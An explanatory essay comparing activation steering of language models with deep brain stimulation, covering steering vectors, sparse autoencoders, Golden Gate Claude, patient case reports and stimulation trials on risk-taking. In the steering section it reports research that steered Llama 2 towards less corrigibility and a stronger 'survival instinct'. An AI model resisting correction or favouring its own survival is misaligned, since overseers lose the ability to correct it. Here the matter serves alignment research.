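# Activation steering in language models compared with deep brain stimulation

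## Deep brain stimulation, activation steering and the difference between knowing and caring

In deep brain stimulation, implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a chosen region of the brain. Neurosurgeons use it mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and also for some patients with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Activation steering is a way to change a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A researcher alters the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as it runs. Both interventions can change a disposition (a stable tendency to choose or act in a certain way, such as taking risks) while leaving most of the patient's or model's abilities intact.

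This shared pattern matters for AI because developers want a model that both understands what people value and acts on it, and a model could do the first without the second. If a small change to a model's internal state alters what it pursues but not what it understands, then its good grasp of human values is weak evidence of how firmly it will act on them. Similarly, adults treated with deep brain stimulation already know a great deal about the world, but what they want sometimes shifts when a clinician changes the current.

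### The electrode and its settings

The surgeon implants a pulse generator, typically below the collarbone, which sends impulses to one or more electrodes in the brain. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the treatment for essential tremor in 1997, for Parkinson's disease in 2002 and for dystonia, a disorder of muscle tone, in 2003 (Sremic, Krsek and Baticic, *Deep Brain Stimulation*, 2025). It allowed the treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder in 2009 under a humanitarian exemption. In Parkinson's disease, the usual target is the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps hold back action. In obsessive-compulsive disorder, surgeons have tried several targets, including the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward circuitry, and a nearby bundle of fibres from the prefrontal cortex.

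After the operation, a clinician can adjust four settings. Each electrode has several metal contacts, and the choice of contact determines which tissue receives the current. Amplitude is the strength of each pulse, typically 0.7 to 4 milliamps. Pulse width is its duration, from 30 to 200 microseconds. The fourth setting is frequency. In movement disorders, the benefit grows gradually from 60 pulses a second up to 130–180 or beyond, according to *Neurophysiological mechanisms of deep brain stimulation across spatiotemporal resolutions* (Neumann, Steiner and Milosevic, 2023). At a common setting of 60 microseconds and 130 pulses a second, the main phase of the pulses takes up less than one percent of the time.

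Finding good settings takes trial and error. *The Place of Local Field Potentials in Deep Brain Stimulation Programming*, a review of practice in Parkinson's disease, describes the standard routine, in which the clinician holds pulse width and frequency constant, tries the contacts one after another, and raises the amplitude in steps of half a milliamp or half a volt. The aim is to find the lowest amplitude that helps and the lowest that causes unwanted effects, because the usable range lies between them. Feedback is fast because stiffness in the patient's wrist usually eases within seconds. *Stimulation settings in subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* covers one centre, where staff switch the stimulator on about a week after surgery and test the contacts again at three months. Patients there can usually change the amplitude themselves, within limits, with a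 handheld device.

Clinicians treating psychiatric patients have no sign as quick as a loosening wrist. They often go by a visible emotional response, but *Mechanisms of DBS* (Shea, Feigen and colleagues, 2025) finds no evidence that this response predicts who will improve. It also describes the case that began the treatment's use in psychiatry, a 39-year-old woman who had lived with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder for more than twenty years. Her anxiety and obsessive thinking lifted almost at once under stimulation and returned when the current stopped. After two weeks of constant stimulation, her parents estimated that her compulsive behaviour had fallen by about 90 percent. A 2008 double-blind trial of stimulation to the subthalamic nucleus provided more rigorous evidence than one patient and her parents' estimate. Symptoms fell during active stimulation but not during sham stimulation,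 when the electrodes were in place without the active current. The 17 patients who had the surgery also had 15 serious adverse events between them, some caused by the operation and others, such as a passing hypomania, by the stimulation.

### What the pulses do to a circuit

Nobody fully understands why deep brain stimulation works. The oldest idea is that it acts as a reversible lesion, silencing the tissue around the electrode. Destroying a small part of the same structures also relieves Parkinson's symptoms, and in three patients, injecting a local anaesthetic or an inhibitory drug into the subthalamic nucleus quietened its cells and eased the symptoms at the same time. But recordings from monkeys count against simple silencing. The subthalamic nucleus excites a structure called the globus pallidus, and stimulating the nucleus made pallidal cells fire more, which would not happen if the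 nucleus were silenced.

Part of the answer is that a cell's body and its output fibre can behave differently. Shea and colleagues describe a computer model in which a pulse triggers the output fibres of cells within about 1.5 millimetres of the electrode even while the cell bodies fall quiet. This led to the "informational lesion" hypothesis, which holds that cells firing in time with the stimulator cannot pass on their own pattern, so the rest of the circuit stops receiving the diseased signal although the cells are still active. The hypothesis also explains why frequency matters, because slow pulses only add to a cell's own activity while fast ones mask it.

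Other researchers look for the mechanism beyond the target. Pulses travel backwards along fibres to the cortex as well as forwards, and experiments in rodents suggested that the backward activation produced the therapeutic effect. But in monkeys this activation was unstable over time, and it did not appear at all when the electrode was in the globus pallidus, where stimulation also relieves symptoms, as it does in the subthalamic nucleus. Yuan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear dynamics and multiscale mechanisms of deep brain stimulation*, treat the diseased network as stuck in an overly synchronised rhythm and the pulses as pushing it out of that rhythm. In Parkinson's disease, the drop in one such rhythm, in the beta band, closely parallels clinical improvement. Yuan and colleagues present this as a framework for organising the older mechanisms, not replacing them. It can explain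 why the same pulses have different effects depending on what the network is doing when they arrive.

The effect of stimulation also depends on the tissue. High-frequency pulses suppress cells in the subthalamic nucleus, while cells in one part of the thalamus fire more at first and then their firing declines, because the two structures receive different mixtures of exciting and inhibiting inputs. Neumann and colleagues conclude that experts do not agree on a single theory of how deep brain stimulation works. A clinician therefore knows the settings and can watch the patient, but only partly understands how the settings produce the effects.

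### The residual stream and the steering vector

With a language model, the intervention itself is known exactly. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector starts as a numerical code for the token. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original code and the outputs of all earlier layers. It may have a few hundred dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

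The stream is a shared channel that does no computing of its own. What one layer adds stays there until another layer cancels it. The individual numbers have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same behaviour. So researchers trying to find a property such as honesty or cheerfulness in a model usually look for a direction in the space.

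The usual way to find a direction is by contrast. The researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, runs the model on both, records the activations at a chosen layer, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other. The result is the steering vector, v. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their two sets from multiple-choice questions. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that showed the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer, so that most of what the two versions had in common cancelled out. To steer, the researcher adds the vector to the residual stream while the model runs:

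h' = h + αv

Here h is the stream at one token position, h' is the stream after the change, and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the other way. It is also possible to remove a direction. With v scaled to length one, the formula is

h' = h − (h·v)v

where h·v, the dot product, measures how much of h lies along v.

A two-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The component of h along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with α = 3 adds 3v, or (1.8, 2.4), to h and gives (3.8, 3.4). The component along v is now 3.8 × 0.6 + 3.4 × 0.8 = 5, an increase of exactly α. Removing the component from the original h means subtracting 2v, or (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along v is zero.

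Removing the part along v leaves (0.8, −0.6), whether one starts from the original vector or the steered one. Neither steering nor removal changes anything at right angles to v. This is the geometric reason to hope that steering might change one disposition and spare the rest, but it holds only at the point where the researcher adds the vector. Later layers combine the parts of the altered stream in nonlinear ways, and other properties may lie partly along v to begin with. The push in the example would also be a strong one, since it has length 3 and the original vector only about 2.2. Researchers often give the strength relative to the normal length of the stream, because too strong a push makes the output incoherent.

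A change in behaviour after steering could come from any disturbance of that size. To rule this out, researchers also steer with a random vector of equal length, called a random-direction control. Srivastav (2026) used this control in *Steering the Language Axis*, which steered a small Qwen model along a direction that separates English from Chinese. When the model was writing in English, steering made 99.4 percent of the output characters Chinese, compared with 2.7 percent for the random vector. Steering in the other direction cut the Chinese share to 0.1 percent, compared with 86.6 percent for the random vector. In a trial of brain stimulation, a sham period rules out the effects of surgery and expectation. But because no current is applied during the sham period, it cannot separate the effect of stimulating a particular place from the effect of stimulating anywhere nearby. Applying equal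 current at another site would be a closer match to the random vector.

Panickssery and colleagues steered traits closer to motivation than choice of language, such as corrigibility, the willingness to let people change or correct the system. One test question was whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Adding a "survival instinct" vector raised the score for that trait from 0.35 to 0.63. The method did not work for every trait. Adding the vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, slightly lowered that score, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it. Scores on a general test with questions from 57 academic subjects stayed about the same under steering.

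The method also works on much more capable models. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the mean across all emotions. Then they asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. For half of the activities, they added emotion vectors to the activations on the words describing them, scaled to half the residual stream's usual length. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with its rival would now win about 77 percent of the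 time with the "blissful" vector and 15 percent with the "hostile" one. Because the steering was applied to the descriptions of the activities, it may have changed how the model represented them more than it changed the model's goals.

### Knowing and caring

Knowing here means representing facts, including facts about what people value, well enough to use them. Caring about something means organising one's choices around bringing it about, not just representing it correctly. A confidence trickster may know exactly what a victim loves and fears, and use that knowledge without aiming at the victim's good. Both definitions concern function, so they apply to a model whether or not it feels anything.

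By this standard, one changed answer is not enough to show a change in caring. Srivastav's model wrote Chinese under steering, but nothing in the experiment suggests it would have made any effort to keep a conversation in Chinese. Better evidence would be choices that shift together across many situations, including some where the same goal requires different actions.

Writing about AI has long made the point that knowing about a value and caring about it can differ in principle. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* observes that training on vast amounts of human text gives models an early grasp of concepts like helpfulness and honesty, but grants that a system could have this grasp without the motivation ("the genie knows but doesn't care"). *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, defends the more general thesis that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals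 can vary independently, so understanding kindness does not by itself make an agent value it. This thesis is about which minds are possible, and it leaves open how easily anyone could change what an existing model wants without changing what it knows.

A textbook artificial agent has one component that predicts what will happen, another that scores outcomes, and a planner that searches for actions with high scores. Changing the scores changes what the agent pursues but leaves its knowledge intact. A language model has no such scoring component for an engineer to swap. The same residual stream carries grammar, facts, tone and whatever inclines the model towards one action over another. The architecture alone does not determine whether steering can change what the model pursues without damaging what it knows. The structures that let a model recognise kindness may also make it act kindly, in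 which case disrupting the behaviour would damage the recognition. Or the two may depend on directions different enough that a vector can change one alone.

The brain has no cleanly separate scoring component either, though some regions, like the nucleus accumbens, are more involved in reward than others. So in both fields, the way to separate knowing from caring is to intervene and measure both what the patient or model chooses and what they know. The corrigibility experiment comes close to this design, but its knowledge test covers academic subjects, so we can't tell from a steady score whether the model's understanding of what people value also stayed the same.

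### Where the comparison came from

Much of the current work on steering goes back to *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). Earlier researchers had searched for steering vectors by optimisation, which was slow. Turner and colleagues showed that a single pair of prompts could be enough. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love", multiplied the difference by a chosen coefficient and added the result to the activations of GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters). Given a prompt beginning "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult and the steered model a declaration of love. A vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2 percent to more than 90 percent, without worsening the model's predictions of unrelated text. They compared such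 vectors to "virtual bias terms", constants that act as if they were part of the network. They also tested the steered model on nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences and concluded that it had kept its knowledge.

Turner was already thinking about goals, and had worked with collaborators to subtract a "cheese vector" from a small network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The network then ignored the cheese but could still find its way around. In an online discussion of steering, Turner explained the idea with the example of a hungry person who has learned to turn towards the donut shop and away from the train station. The person does this every time, so they learn nothing more from rewards at that corner. But their mood still varies, and they want a donut more near the shop, where they can smell the donuts, than near the station. Subtracting the mood near the station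 from the mood near the shop gives a "donut vector". Adding this vector would make the person want donuts more everywhere, without new learning or rewiring. Turner offered this as a way to convey the idea, and was unsure whether language models really work like this.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents a similar view, that steering vectors strengthen or suppress what a model already has and are not meant to teach it anything new. If that is right, steering is well suited to changing dispositions but poorly suited to adding knowledge, and one would expect roughly the same of electrical stimulation in the brain.

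Turner used hunger to illustrate activation steering and didn't mention electrodes. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) argue that a written prompt is itself a kind of activation steering. Its summary for general readers compares activation steering to a neuroscientist stimulating a brain region to trigger a behaviour. The comparison is a one-line illustration, and the paper's argument doesn't depend on it.

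Others have disputed which human comparison is right. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, compares weak steering to an intrusive thought and strong steering to a delusion or obsessive-compulsive disorder, which is itself sometimes treated with deep brain stimulation. A commenter preferred to compare steering to drugs, because drugs also come in doses and a person can notice their effects and resist them. The reply was that drugs act on the brain's general workings and never on particular thoughts or beliefs, so no drug makes people believe that their name is Jonas Jarlsson or bring up rabbits in every conversation.

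## A patient's new taste for Johnny Cash and a model fixed on the Golden Gate Bridge

One man treated with deep brain stimulation came to listen to almost nothing except Johnny Cash. Mantione, Figee and Denys (2014) call him Mr. B. in *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation*. He was 59 when he came to their department in Amsterdam, and he had lived with obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He feared uncertainty and illogical things, hoarded, and sought reassurance. Drugs and psychotherapy had not controlled his symptoms. In December 2006, surgeons implanted two electrodes aimed at the nucleus accumbens, one on each side of the brain.

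### Mr. B. and "Ring of Fire"

The clinicians settled on 5 volts, 185 pulses a second and a pulse width of 90 microseconds. (The case report has "ms", but a pulse can't last 90 milliseconds when a new one begins about every 5.) Within six weeks of surgery Mr. B. was less anxious and could postpone his compulsions. The clinicians then added a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. By six months his score on the standard scale for obsessive-compulsive symptoms had dropped from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt confident, calm and assertive, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

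Music had never mattered much to him. He listened to Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones, liked the Stones best, and had kept the same tastes for decades. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He tried more of Cash's songs and loved the raw, low voice, especially in performances from the 1970s and 1980s, when it was fuller. He bought all the CDs and DVDs. He paced the room as he listened, feeling like the hero of a film, and said there was a Cash song for every emotion. He gave up his other music almost entirely. This went on for years, and the songs never annoyed him.

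Mr. B.'s preference for Cash depended on the stimulation. When the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash, apparently without realising it, and went back to old favourites such as the Stones, so he had not lost his taste for them. Mantione and colleagues report no tests of his memory, his knowledge of music or his other preferences, so little else is known about what stayed the same.

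They considered whether Mr. B.'s interest in Cash was a new obsession and concluded that it was not. He enjoyed listening, felt no anxiety beforehand, and was not distressed when something prevented it. He also spent money and time on Cash over several years and in many moods, which suggests he had come to care about the music.

### The patient who stopped smoking

Denys and other colleagues in Amsterdam also treated a 47-year-old woman who feared dirt and cleaned excessively. She smoked nearly two packs of cigarettes a day and weighed 107 kilograms. Like Mr. B., she had electrodes in the nucleus accumbens. Her stimulator ran at 3.5 volts, with the same frequency and pulse width as his. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity*, a review, her symptom score fell from 38 to 2 within five months, and the time she spent on obsessions and compulsions fell from 20 hours a day to less than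 one.

About seven months after surgery, she realised that she no longer depended on her compulsions but still depended on cigarettes. According to the journal's press release on Newswise, *Case Report May Lend Insights into Brain Involvement in Compulsions*, she noticed that non-smokers looked healthier and more relaxed, decided to quit, and did so the next day. She had no cravings or withdrawal symptoms, although her husband still smoked. When she later persuaded him to stop, he had serious withdrawal symptoms. Two weeks after her last cigarette, she decided to lose weight and changed her diet with a dietitian's help. At two years, she weighed 71 kilograms and still had no desire to smoke. The original case report, *Smoking cessation and weight loss after chronic deep brain stimulation* (2010), describes both changes as effortless.

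Relief from illness could explain much of this. The woman said she had tranquillity in her head for the first time in many years, which let her stop her compulsions and then think about other habits. Someone who gets back 19 hours a day has more time to plan meals and exercise. Mr. B. was also calmer and more confident, and Mantione and colleagues suggest that Cash's music may have suited the image of Mr. B. II. His old taste returned when the stimulators stopped, but his anxiety could have returned too, so this doesn't rule out relief as the explanation. A better test would be to switch the stimulator off briefly without telling the patient, and offer a choice of music before any symptoms came back.

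Other patients give some reason to doubt that relief fully explains such changes. *Remission of alcohol dependency following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* describes a 54-year-old patient who had the operation for a severe anxiety disorder. The anxiety did not improve, but the patient's alcohol dependence eased markedly. The review *Deep Brain Stimulation in Drug Addiction Treatment* covers ten long-term smokers who had stimulation for various psychiatric conditions and Tourette syndrome. Three quit and the other seven smoked less, so the woman's result was better than most, but she was not the only one to quit.

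The evidence on Johnny Cash comes from a single patient. Clinicians write up surprising cases and don't report patients whose taste in music stays the same. The preference came and went with the stimulation, which makes coincidence less likely, but the interruptions were accidental, and the case report does not give their number.

### Golden Gate Claude

The best-known counterpart in a language model comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). Panickssery and colleagues had built their steering vectors from contrasts chosen in advance, but Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained a second network to find directions in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet without telling it what to look for. They started from the hypothesis that a model represents each concept, or "feature", as a direction, and fits in more concepts than it has dimensions by using directions that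 are almost at right angles to each other.

The second network is called a sparse autoencoder. It learns to rebuild the residual stream from a very long list of directions while using only a few of them at a time. First it computes how active each feature is:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ·h + bᵢ)

Here h is the residual stream, and wᵢ and bᵢ are learned numbers that determine what the feature responds to. Then it rebuilds the stream by adding up the feature directions dᵢ, each of length one, in proportion to their activity:

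ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimizes the squared difference between h and ĥ plus a penalty on the total activity. The penalty pushes most features to zero. Templeton and colleagues applied the method halfway through the model's layers. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65 percent of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so the result was far from a full inventory.

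To find out what a feature represented, the researchers looked at the text that activated it. For one feature, almost all the text that activated it most strongly referred to the Golden Gate Bridge. Similar bridges and other tourist attractions activated it more weakly. It also responded to the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

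The researchers then "clamped" the feature, which means that they held its activity at a fixed value c wherever the model was reading or writing. They left the part of the stream that the autoencoder could not rebuild as it was, so the change amounts to

h' = h + (c − f)d

This is the usual steering formula with a strength of c − f, which varies from token to token so that the feature always ends up at the same level. Suppose the feature's highest observed activity in ordinary text is 1, and c is 10. The intervention adds 10d in a sentence about pelicans, where f is 0, and 9d in a sentence where the feature is already at its maximum. Templeton and colleagues set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and at that level the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

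In the same week of May 2024, Anthropic put this version of the model online for 24 hours. In Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model recommends spending ten dollars on driving across the bridge and paying the toll, and writes a love story about a car longing to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Willison's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024) records that when a user asked for names for a pet pelican, the model's first suggestion was "Golden Gate". The bridge kept coming up, sometimes after what looked like attempts to change the subject. Anthropic had not instructed the model to play a bridge or retrained it.

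It is harder to say whether the model liked the bridge. Choosing the toll over everything else ten dollars could buy looks like a preference. The pelican's name looks more like one topic crowding out others, and the model's claim to be the bridge does not show that it wanted anything for the bridge. Mr. B. gave up the Beatles for Cash, but the model's replies do not show what, if anything, it would have given up.

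### Pulses without content and vectors with content

No setting on Mr. B.'s stimulator corresponded to Johnny Cash. A woman stimulated in the same brain region at similar settings lost interest in cigarettes. Mr. B.'s taste for Cash came from happening to hear him on the radio, and from whatever in Mr. B.'s own history made that voice and rhythm appealing.

Experiments on rats show more clearly how stimulation with no content of its own can create a desire for a particular thing. In *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*, Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) made cells in the amygdala sensitive to light, then activated them with a laser whenever a rat earned one particular reward, sucrose for some rats and cocaine for others. The rats pursued whichever reward came with the laser and ignored the other. By the fourth day they chose the paired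 reward 87 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for control rats, whose cells did not respond to the light.

Other rats got the laser when they approached a metal rod that gave electric shocks. Control rats touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. The stimulated rats kept returning to it, taking an average of eight shocks on the third day, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. They flinched at each shock just as the controls did, so the shock seems to have stayed unpleasant. When the researchers left the laser off, seven of eight rats approached and touched the rod less than half as often. As with Mr. B., the attraction depended at least partly on continued stimulation, though these rats, unlike him, had no psychiatric illness to recover from.

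*Role of laterodorsal tegmentum projections to nucleus accumbens in reward-related behaviors* reports an effect similar to the one seen with the amygdala, but from stimulating fibres that run into the nucleus accumbens. Rats could press either of two levers for the same food pellet, and they came to prefer the one that also triggered the stimulation.

The rat experiments also suggest that stimulation cannot make just anything attractive. The amygdala stimulation did not make rats pursue a wooden block or an unelectrified copy of the rod. When Warlow and colleagues paired it with cues for a foot shock that the rats could not control, it made them more fearful. It seems to have amplified whatever significance a thing had in the situation. Timing alone can't explain Mr. B.'s choice either, because his stimulators ran all the time and everything he heard in those months coincided with the pulses.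 Mantione and colleagues suggest that the stimulation changed how his brain responded to rhythm and tone, the qualities that he said gripped him. If they are right, the pulses made him more likely to take to some kinds of music than others, and he settled on Cash because he happened to hear him on the radio.

The researchers who made Golden Gate Claude could select the bridge from a list of features, whereas no surgeon could have selected Johnny Cash for Mr. B. When the researchers clamped a different feature, one for transit infrastructure, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. The model had already learned about the bridge in training, and the autoencoder only located what was there, just as Mr. B.'s brain supplied its own material.

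### Giving a model a general push towards liking

A closer match to Mr. B.'s case would be to steer a model along a direction for liking in general and see what it comes to like. The emotion vectors of Sofroniew and colleagues are general in this way, but the researchers chose the objects by adding the vectors to the words for particular activities. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a direction that predicts which of two tasks a model will choose, and showed that steering along it controls those choices in Gemma-3-27B. In open-ended conversation, steering along it amplified whatever persona the model had already taken on, so the context supplied the content, much as the radio did for Mr. B.

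*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) comes closest to the full experiment. Berg and Kaiser built a steering vector by contrasting passages depicting good states, such as contentment and relief, with passages depicting bad ones, such as dread and frustration. They told a model that it was in one of two places with meaningless names, like "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and asked it to describe its experience there. The model visited each zone six times, with steering on in only one zone. They then turned the steering off and asked which zone it would like to continue in. The stronger the positive steering had been, the more the model favoured the steered zone.

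The steered descriptions were also more cheerful, so the model could have been choosing the nicer text. Berg and Kaiser therefore had the model write all the descriptions without steering, and applied the vector only while it reread those for one zone. The words were now identical in every condition, and only the model's cache differed, meaning the stored results of earlier processing that it uses to write the next word. The choice still shifted with the strength of the steering in five of the seven models, and random directions of equal size had much smaller effects. When the researchers asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed. Most of the models could still repeat the descriptions accurately, so the steering had changed their preference but left their memory of the text largely intact.

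This resembles the rat experiments, because Berg and Kaiser chose which zone to pair with steering. It differs from Mr. B.'s case in that the preference remained after the steering stopped, whereas his disappeared when the stimulation stopped. There is also some doubt about what the vector represents. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts? (2026)* argues that vectors built from emotional stories may capture the kind of situation in a story rather than a feeling about it, and that most published steering experiments would give the same results either way. Berg and Kaiser's passages also describe situations, such as soup simmering with nowhere to be before dark. When they rewrote the visits as those of a person called Maya, steering during her visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits had. The vector may therefore make a place seem good for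 anyone, rather than make the model fond of it.

To match Mr. B.'s case more closely, a researcher would leave the liking vector on at a constant strength, without pairing it with anything, while the model worked through a long, varied stream of songs, people and topics. The model would then make choices that required it to give something up, once with steering on and once with it off. A second group of runs would use a random direction as a control. Changing the order of the material between runs would help explain any attachment that formed. A favourite that depended on what came first would be due to chance, while one that appeared every time would more likely come from the model's training. Steering might also just make the model like everything a little more, in which case a general push would not be enough to produce a fixation like Mr. B.'s.

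## Risk and patience in people whose subthalamic nucleus is stimulated

Mr. B.'s stimulators stopped only by accident, and nobody counted his choices when they did. Researchers can experiment more easily with Parkinson's patients, many of whom have electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus. A researcher can switch the current on and off while one patient makes dozens of small decisions about money. If stimulation changes how much risk people take or how patient they are, the share of risky or impatient choices should change with the current.

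### One second of current before a bet

In *Intermittent subthalamic nucleus deep brain stimulation induces risk-aversive behavior in human subjects*, Patel, Herrington and colleagues (2018) had patients play a card game against a computer. The deck held only the even cards from 2 to 10, and the higher card won. The patient saw their own card, bet $5 or $20, and then saw the computer's card. It makes sense to bet $20 on a 10 and $5 on a 2. With a 6, winning and losing are equally likely, so the bet depends only on the patient's attitude to risk.

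The researchers recruited 13 patients who were at least six months past surgery and taking their usual medication. They applied current only in rounds where the patient held a 6. In some of these rounds, chosen at random, the patient received one second of stimulation just before choosing. In others, the one-second stimulation came at the start of the round, and in the rest there was none. The researchers had first lowered the voltage until the patient could not tell whether the current was on, which left it at about 1 volt, compared with 2.9 volts in the patients' normal treatment.

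Patients bet $20 in 48 percent of rounds without stimulation, 49 percent of rounds with early stimulation, and 33 percent of rounds with stimulation just before the choice (p = 0.009). The early stimulation serves as a control, showing that the increase in caution depends on when the current comes.

Of the 11 patients that Patel and colleagues list individually, seven staked $20 less often under stimulation, three did so more often and one did not change. The average for these patients fell from 47 to 42 percent, much less than the 15 points reported for the group, probably because the group figure averages over sessions and some patients played more sessions than others. Each patient's score is also based on few rounds. With two sessions of about 108 rounds and five equally common cards, a patient would have held a 6 about 14 times in each condition, so two bets either way would change the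 score by 14 points.

The patients who took the most risks at first tended to reduce them the most, while the most cautious patient went from 11 to 33 percent. Chance alone could produce this pattern, because an extreme score on a few rounds is usually followed by a less extreme one. But *Deep-Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Selectively Decreases Risky Choice* (Adams, Vonder Haar and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar pattern in rats, with stimulation of the same nucleus reducing risky choices only in animals that had preferred risk.

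### Fewer bets in Shanghai

A second team, Voon, Manssuer and colleagues (2024), tried a similar game at a hospital in Shanghai in *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus*. They showed patients one card face up and another face down, with values from 1 to 10. The patient could bet one yuan that the hidden card was higher, or decline and neither win nor lose. The researchers recorded brain activity in 25 patients during the game. On a separate day, they stimulated 15 of these patients, on the right side of the brain only, for one second during the decision. They did this only when the open card was a 4, 5, 6 or 7, because patients' choices on the other cards were already so consistent that stimulation could have changed them little.

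Patients bet less often with stimulation than without it (P = 0.010), a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's d = 0.72). The researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts only a fall in betting as evidence, because a different team, Patel and colleagues, had already found a fall using a different game. A two-tailed test would give a P value of about 0.02.

The Shanghai result may have another explanation. Patients bet with the right thumb and declined with the left, and each side of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand. *Subthalamic control of impulsive actions*, a 2024 review by Herz, Frank and colleagues, describes an experiment in which stimulation stopped patients from slowing down, but only when they answered with the hand opposite the stimulated side. Stimulation on the right may therefore have made the "no bet" button easier to press than the "bet" button.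 Patel and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly switching the two stakes between the left and right buttons.

The effect may also depend on where in the nucleus the current goes. The upper part of the subthalamic nucleus is more involved in movement, and the lower part in emotion and thought. Voon and colleagues used the same two contacts on every patient's electrode, but the electrodes sat at slightly different heights. The lower these contacts were, the more risk the patient took under stimulation (r = −0.63, P = 0.010). Without stimulation, the correlation was weaker and could easily be due to chance (r = −0.32, P = 0.3). The analysis included 15 people, and the researchers describe it as exploratory.

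Clinicians find that stimulating the subthalamic nucleus can cause hypomania, an elated state in which people often take more risks. Voon and colleagues report rates of up to 4 percent in Parkinson's disease and 30 percent in obsessive-compulsive disorder, where surgeons target a part of the nucleus more involved in emotion. Clinicians can end the episode by lowering the voltage or moving the current to a higher contact on the electrode. A small difference in where the electrode lies might therefore determine whether the treatment makes a patient more cautious or more reckless.

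### Money now or more money later

Impatience is another form of impulsiveness, and researchers usually measure it by offering a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In *No Effect of Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation on Intertemporal Decision-Making*, Seinstra, Wojtecki and colleagues (2016) gave patients 66 choices between some amount immediately and €20 or €30 in three, six or nine months. They paid out one randomly chosen answer to give patients a reason to answer honestly. They randomly assigned 40 patients to four groups of ten, one for each combination of stimulation on or off and medication on or off. Neither the patient nor the experimenter running the tasks knew whether the stimulator was on.

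Eight patients failed too many of the check questions, for example by choosing nothing now over €20 later. Of the remaining 32, the 18 with stimulation on chose the immediate sum 33.2 times on average, and the 14 with it off did so 27.1 times. This difference could easily arise by chance (p = 0.26). Movement scores differed clearly between the groups, so switching the stimulation on or off had worked.

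To estimate how steeply each patient discounted the future, the researchers used a standard formula:

V = A/(1 + kT)

Here A is the amount, T is the delay in months, V is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, and a larger k means less patience. The average values correspond to a k of about 0.19 with stimulation and 0.11 without, so €20 in six months is worth about €9.40 today to a patient with the stimulator on and €11.90 to one with it off. A real difference of that size would matter, but patients within each group varied so much that it can't be distinguished statistically from zero. Starting from even odds that stimulation has an effect, Seinstra and colleagues calculate a probability of 73 to 81 percent that it has none. They acknowledge that their groups were small but conclude that any short-term effect is probably negligible, which is a stronger claim than these numbers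 support.

Studies that compare patients with themselves give better evidence, because differences between people matter less. Seymour, Barbe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus modulates sensitivity to decision outcome*, tested 22 patients with the stimulator on and off. Out of 220 choices, the patients took the earlier payment an average of 120.5 times with stimulation and 117.1 times without (p = 0.3). Torta, Vizzari and colleagues (2012), in *Impulsivities and Parkinson's Disease*, found that 21 patients were no more averse to waiting under stimulation. *In Parkinson's disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* (Hendriks, Vinke and colleagues, 2024) reports on 20 patients tested in all four combinations of stimulation and medication, whose patience also did not change. They made more mistakes on a letter task that required holding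 back a practised key press, but only when both treatments were on.

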